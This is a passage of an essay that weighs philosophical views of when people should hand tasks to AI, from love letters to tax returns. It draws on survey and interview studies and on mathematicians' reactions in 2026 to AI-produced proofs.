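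| Activity view | Usually delegate | Delegate, for the patients' sake | Write it oneself |
| Mixed view | Delegate | Delegate | Usually write it, perhaps with help |

An experientialist will hand the tax return to an AI because filling it in is tedious, and someone who holds the outcome view will do so because they want only a correct form and the right bill. The implication of the activity view is less obvious, because a complicated return takes effort and competence, and Bradford might have to count completing it as a small achievement. But a person who values activity has good reason to spend the evening on something more worthwhile. They might still do the return themselves if they run a small business and want to understand where its money goes.

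Suppose AI can find the cure for the fatal childhood disease five years before the researcher would, and that the disease kills a thousand children a year. Waiting for her would mean five thousand more children die. The outcome view counts those deaths directly, and experientialism counts the decades of experience the children would lose. The activity view also favours using the AI, because the children would have grown up to climb, argue, cook and raise families, and that activity far outweighs what one researcher loses.

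The verdict could change if very little depended on the result. If the machine offered a cure for hiccups, a few researchers who loved the problem might ask for another month to work on it. Someone who holds the activity view could favor giving them the month, but an outcome theorist would see no reason to wait.

The views disagree more sharply about the love letter. Tom wants to tell Ruth that he loves her, and an AI that knows him well can write a more moving letter than he can. If Ruth never finds out, an experientialist must say that the AI's letter is better for her. It may be better for Tom too, if he dreads writing. The experientialist can warn him that Ruth would be hurt if she found out, but that gives him a reason to be careful that she doesn't, rather than a reason to write the letter himself.

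The outcome view's advice depends on what Tom is trying to bring about. If he wants Ruth to know how he feels, the machine may explain it more accurately than he could. But a love letter also leads its reader to believe that the sender spent time looking for the words. If Tom didn't, Ruth believes something false, and an outcome theorist who cares about that will tell him to admit that he used the machine. Ruth will then know how he feels and who wrote the letter, but she may still be disappointed because she wanted Tom to write it himself. To account for this, the outcome theorist has to count Tom's writing as an outcome, in the wider sense that includes the activity itself.

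On the activity view, the evening Tom spends writing is a large part of what the letter is for. He thinks about Ruth, remembers things they have done together, rejects phrases that aren't true and perhaps finds out what he feels. A machine that produces the sentences can't pay attention to Ruth on his behalf. The letter also matters to Ruth, who does none of the writing. Bostrom and his interviewer discuss a similar case, a wedding speech that may disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it is. Ruth's wish for a letter from Tom gives him the kind of purpose Bostrom was looking for, and she didn't invent the wish to keep him busy.

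A mixed view allows a machine to help. An AI could correct Tom's spelling, or translate the letter if Ruth reads a different language. If Tom had a stroke and could no longer find the words he wanted, the AI could offer him phrases until he recognised what he meant to say. Most of the words would come from the AI, but Tom would still be writing to Ruth.

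## What people hand to AI and what they keep

The four views of value lead to different advice for Tom about his love letter, but they don't predict what people like Tom will do. In 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked their 289 respondents a more general question. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

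| Area of life | Average answer | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights, tracking lost baggage |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, planning repairs |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Budgeting, cancelling subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants, claiming expenses |
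| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication, planning exercise |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories, designing games |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, coping with stress |

People wanted AI to do the whole task in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. Excluding mental health, the averages differ by less than half a point, but strong opposing preferences could still be cancelling each other out, as Slepnev's and Dai's would.

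Each average also covers very different tasks. Communication includes dealing with customer service, which few people would miss, so its high score doesn't mean that people want help with love letters. Nobody can hand over learning a language, because they wouldn't learn it if a machine did the practice for them. One respondent wanted an AI tutor that would "adapt to my level and track my progress". Some of the high scores for learning probably reflect a wish for this kind of help, not for AI to do the activity instead.

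Nearly a third of answers about mental health were "none". Perhaps people think a journal is pointless unless they write it themselves. But they also trusted AI least in this area and worried a lot about privacy, so some may have been thinking about who else would read the journal.

### Worry about a less fulfilling life

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how worried people would be that their life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could fully perform the task. With other factors held constant, people's preference for automation was 0.077 points lower for each extra point of worry on a five-point scale. Someone who was extremely worried would therefore want about 0.3 points less automation than someone who wasn't worried at all. Trust mattered about six times as much, at 0.473 points for each step. A second analysis, which treated the answers as ranked categories, also linked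 worry to wanting less automation, with 20 per cent lower odds of choosing a higher level for each point of worry.

The link is small, but it is an average across tasks that include expense claims as well as stories. The researchers did not test whether it was stronger in some areas than others, and someone who writes fiction might care far more about losing that work than the average suggests.

They say these people fear losing the "experiential value of human involvement", which is the value people get from taking part in a process, beyond the usefulness of its outcome. Their examples include enjoyment and a sense of accomplishment. An experientialist can value both, because both are experiences. The model also didn't adjust for how much people liked each task, so the worry about fulfilment may partly be a wish to keep doing enjoyable things.

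Respondents were imagining an AI agent, and they might behave differently with a real one. Tom might tell a researcher that he would always write to Ruth himself, then let an AI do it when he is busy. All the respondents had used AI before, and 62 per cent had a positive attitude to it. Those who had already used it for a particular task wanted more of that task automated. Using AI may have weakened their attachment to the task, as Slepnev would fear, or the people least attached to the task may have been the first to try AI for it.

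People who wanted AI to do at least some of a task also described how it should work. In two thirds of the usable answers, they asked for help or collaboration. In nearly half, they asked the AI to do the task itself, and some answers included both requests. Wheeler and colleagues describe a common preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One respondent wanted it to act on its own, "but I want to approve and review major changes". However, people explicitly asked for this sort of control in fewer than 9 per cent of answers. Approving work also involves rather little activity. If Tom reads a finished letter and taps "send", he has decided that Ruth should receive it, but he has hardly written to her.

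### Tasks at work

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations a similar question. The workers rated tasks from their own jobs, after thinking about whether they enjoyed them and whether they might lose their job to automation. On average, they favoured automation for 46.1 per cent of 844 tasks. When they wanted a task automated, the most common reason, given in 69 per cent of cases, was to free up time for more valuable work, which means exchanging one activity for another.

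Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed. The correlation was −0.28, where 0 means no relation and −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite. The correlation with fear of losing their job was slightly weaker, at −0.22. Enjoyment makes a difference, but plenty of workers would give up tasks they like or keep tasks they don't.

In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks. Several wanted AI to handle the tedious parts of their work and leave the creating to them. One worker used AI for research but said, "I create my design by myself." A mixed view would recommend roughly this division, although the worker may simply enjoy designing more than research.

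Shao and colleagues also report that, for nearly half of the tasks, workers want more human involvement than AI experts consider necessary. This may not show that people want to take part in their work, because the question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered "considerable" might have been happy to hand the task over but doubted that an AI could do it well alone.

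### Feeling more capable

Questions about how much of a task to hand over can miss what people attempt only because they have help. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, looked at daily life more broadly. They studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore, and interviewed most of them for about two hours at home or at work. The most common experience was feeling more able to shape their own lives.

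Lotte, a flight attendant in her forties, said AI had helped her overcome a lack of skill and start making music as a DJ. Liam photographed a broken door, learned the name of the part he needed to describe, and fixed the door. Koh learned enough about autism to question the people treating his or her son. All three did something they might not have managed alone, which the activity view counts as a gain. Valerie, who works in budgeting, used the time she saved to take two-hour lunches with colleagues. That is also a gain if she would rather talk to them than do the work.

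These reports are compatible with the surveys, because AI can take over one part of a person's life and make another part possible. But Beacock and colleagues define "agency" as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, and they recorded how much agency people felt they had. A person can feel better able to get what they want while doing less to get it, as Alex could if Bailey baked a cake whenever Alex asked, so we would need to know what people now do to tell whether they have become more active.

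Angela's case shows how hard this can be to judge. She had several jobs, had recently lost a parent, and felt estranged from her friends and family. She called the chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with helping her improve her health, leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. She carried out these major changes herself. But she also said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT", and the chatbot now did much of what that friend had done for her. Someone who values activity should welcome what Angela did about her manager and still wish she had a friend she could help and who could help her.

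Many people who felt more capable also feared losing their abilities. Travis, who used AI to analyse data, once caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. "You're getting dumb," he told himself. Valerie worried about becoming too reliant on AI. Yet most people with such worries did not plan to change how they used it.

The participants were enthusiastic early users, so their experience may not be typical. Google, which sells AI products, funded the research. The interviews took place in 2025, before AI agents were widespread. Someone who asks a chatbot how to mend a door still has to mend it, whereas an agent might book a carpenter.

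### Skill, ownership and effort

Travis was worried about losing a skill. Slepnev would also object to leaving a skill unused, even if it stayed intact. Researchers can detect a lost skill by taking the machine away and testing people, but no test of ability can show that people have stopped using a skill they still have.

Three studies that Wheeler and colleagues summarise are mainly about what people feel and do while AI is helping them. Draxler and colleagues found in 2024 that people felt less ownership of text that AI had written for them, although they still declared themselves its authors. Kobiella and colleagues reported in 2024 that young professionals felt less productive and accomplished when ChatGPT took the challenge and authorship out of their work. In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, office workers and other professionals who had more confidence in AI said they put less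 effort into critical thinking.

None of these findings shows that anyone lost a skill, since a person can make less effort today and be as capable as ever. They also don't show that activity has final value, because a hedonist too would consider it bad to lack a sense of accomplishment.

An experiment could separate loss of skill from a lost sense of accomplishment by having some people write essays and giving others finished ones. Researchers would ask both groups how they felt about the essays, then test how well they wrote without help a month later. This would still measure only the feeling of accomplishment, not the value of having written something.

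Teachers have a practical reason to care about both losses. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) describes how an undergraduate mathematics research programme in Duluth, Minnesota, handled AI that year. The staff decided against a ban, partly because they could hardly have enforced it fairly, and suggested that students think hard about a problem for a day or so before asking AI for help. They had expected students to use AI too much, but many solved difficult problems with little or none. The staff told students that the main aim was to become familiar with research, including the experience of prolonged effort on a difficult problem. A student who received the solution on the first morning would have missed that. But students who apply for such a programme probably like hard problems more than most students do, and the effort was also meant to train them.

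### Mathematics in autumn 2026

When Shao and colleagues collected their data in early 2025, AI experts thought that most of the work needed continuous human involvement in only two of the 104 occupations, aerospace engineering and mathematics. By November 2026, the mathematician Bryna Kra was telling an audience at MIT that her field had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*).

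That month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had worked on it with the company's AI, Claude, for about six weeks. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report, the proof was about 17 million lines of code long. Computers had confirmed that it was correct, but people had not yet had time to understand how it worked.

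Alpöge took part in this discovery, but other mathematicians only received the theorem. One of them, in Italy, had worked on the problem independently for almost twelve years and hurriedly released an unfinished manuscript at about the same time. This mathematician was in much the same position as the researcher who reads that a stranger has found the cure she was looking for, except that no children's lives depended on the result.

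Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had already written in September that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Aaronson can still prove theorems, and they will be as hard for him as before. But he expects to lose the good that Hurka described, of producing something valuable that would not otherwise exist.

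### The theorem, the understanding or the search

Some mathematicians are glad to have the theorems. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career" and has used it to prove new results. That qualification matters because an established professor has less to fear from AI than a student does. Najib Idrissi, an associate professor in Paris, sees no good reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Idrissi also describes finally using years of notes on ideas that might otherwise have gone unexplored. Idrissi hands over some of the proving, but when a model produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks other models to look for mistakes and then reads it critically.

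Others care more about understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. Tristan Buckmaster similarly said on the MIT panel, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding." By that standard, people still have a lot to do after a computer has checked 17 million lines of code.

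But wanting to understand a proof is different from wanting to discover it. If an AI explained the proof clearly enough, mathematicians could understand it without having found any of it, though they would miss out on the years of not knowing. Dai hopes for roughly this kind of understanding in philosophy.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to care less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgement and communication. They think universities should judge candidates by talks and discussions as well as papers. An anecdote from Bessis suggests how big a change this would be. Bessis announced a favourite theorem in an informal remark on the last slide of a talk, never wrote out the proof, and now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to do so. If mathematicians wanted only understanding, they would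 still have had a reason to write out the proof. AI could have the same effect on a much larger scale if most of the credit is gone before people have understood the results.

The clearest statement in favour of the search comes from Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher in India. In Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Sadhukhan describes enjoying the discovery of an idea even when others already know it, and an "additional happiness" when it seems new. Sadhukhan has used substantial AI help in a few papers and says the experience was different.

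AI will make the pleasure of adding something new rarer, but Sadhukhan can go on rediscovering known ideas however many theorems machines prove, as long as nobody gives away the answer. Both are still pleasures, so an experientialist can value them too. Someone can love one part of their work and happily get help with another. Sadhukhan used ChatGPT to help organise and draft the essay, which many essayists would want to do themselves.

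Some mathematicians want rules to protect the human search. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes the mathematician Weinreich's proposal that university departments reserve posts for people who avoid AI and give more credit to papers written without it. The post connects this with the idea that mathematics is an art. A painter doesn't have to stop because a machine has painted something better. But mathematicians build on each other's results more than painters do, and the post says it is unclear whether an "AI-free" paper could cite a theorem that AI had helped to prove.

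Kirwin Hampshire, who is just starting out as a mathematician, is not consoled by the thought that people can still write proofs for fun. Hampshire complains partly that nobody will pay for it, but in *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (2026) also describes a "profound spiritual crisis" and thinks such consolations obscure the real problem. Suits's grasshopper would have called proving theorems for fun the best kind of life. Hampshire's reaction suggests that a difficult activity isn't enough for some people, who also want it to matter to something beyond itself.

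### What young mathematicians said

In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while nine per cent said it had risen.

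This question was about careers, so the answers don't show what the respondents value. A student who loved the search as much as ever could say that their chances had fallen because they expected universities to hire fewer mathematicians, and 76 per cent did think it would be harder for them to get a permanent post. Another student might have lost all interest in proving things but intend to stay for the salary.

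Two other results are more relevant. Seventy-seven per cent felt less motivated to do mathematical research, while 10 per cent felt more motivated. Eighty-six people, about a third of the sample, said they would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and only 6 said they would be "very happy". Someone who wanted only the theorem should be pleased. But a student who had built a thesis around the problem would have good reason to be upset, even if they had never enjoyed working on it. It would be more revealing to ask the students whether, if they were promised a permanent job and full credit for the result, they would open an envelope containing the proof now or keep trying.

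The students' use of AI is no better a guide to what they value. Among those who use it for research, more than half dislike using it, yet more than 60 per cent pay for it themselves, according to DeepTech. About 17 per cent of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. If that is right, some of these students are paying to hand over work they would rather do themselves.
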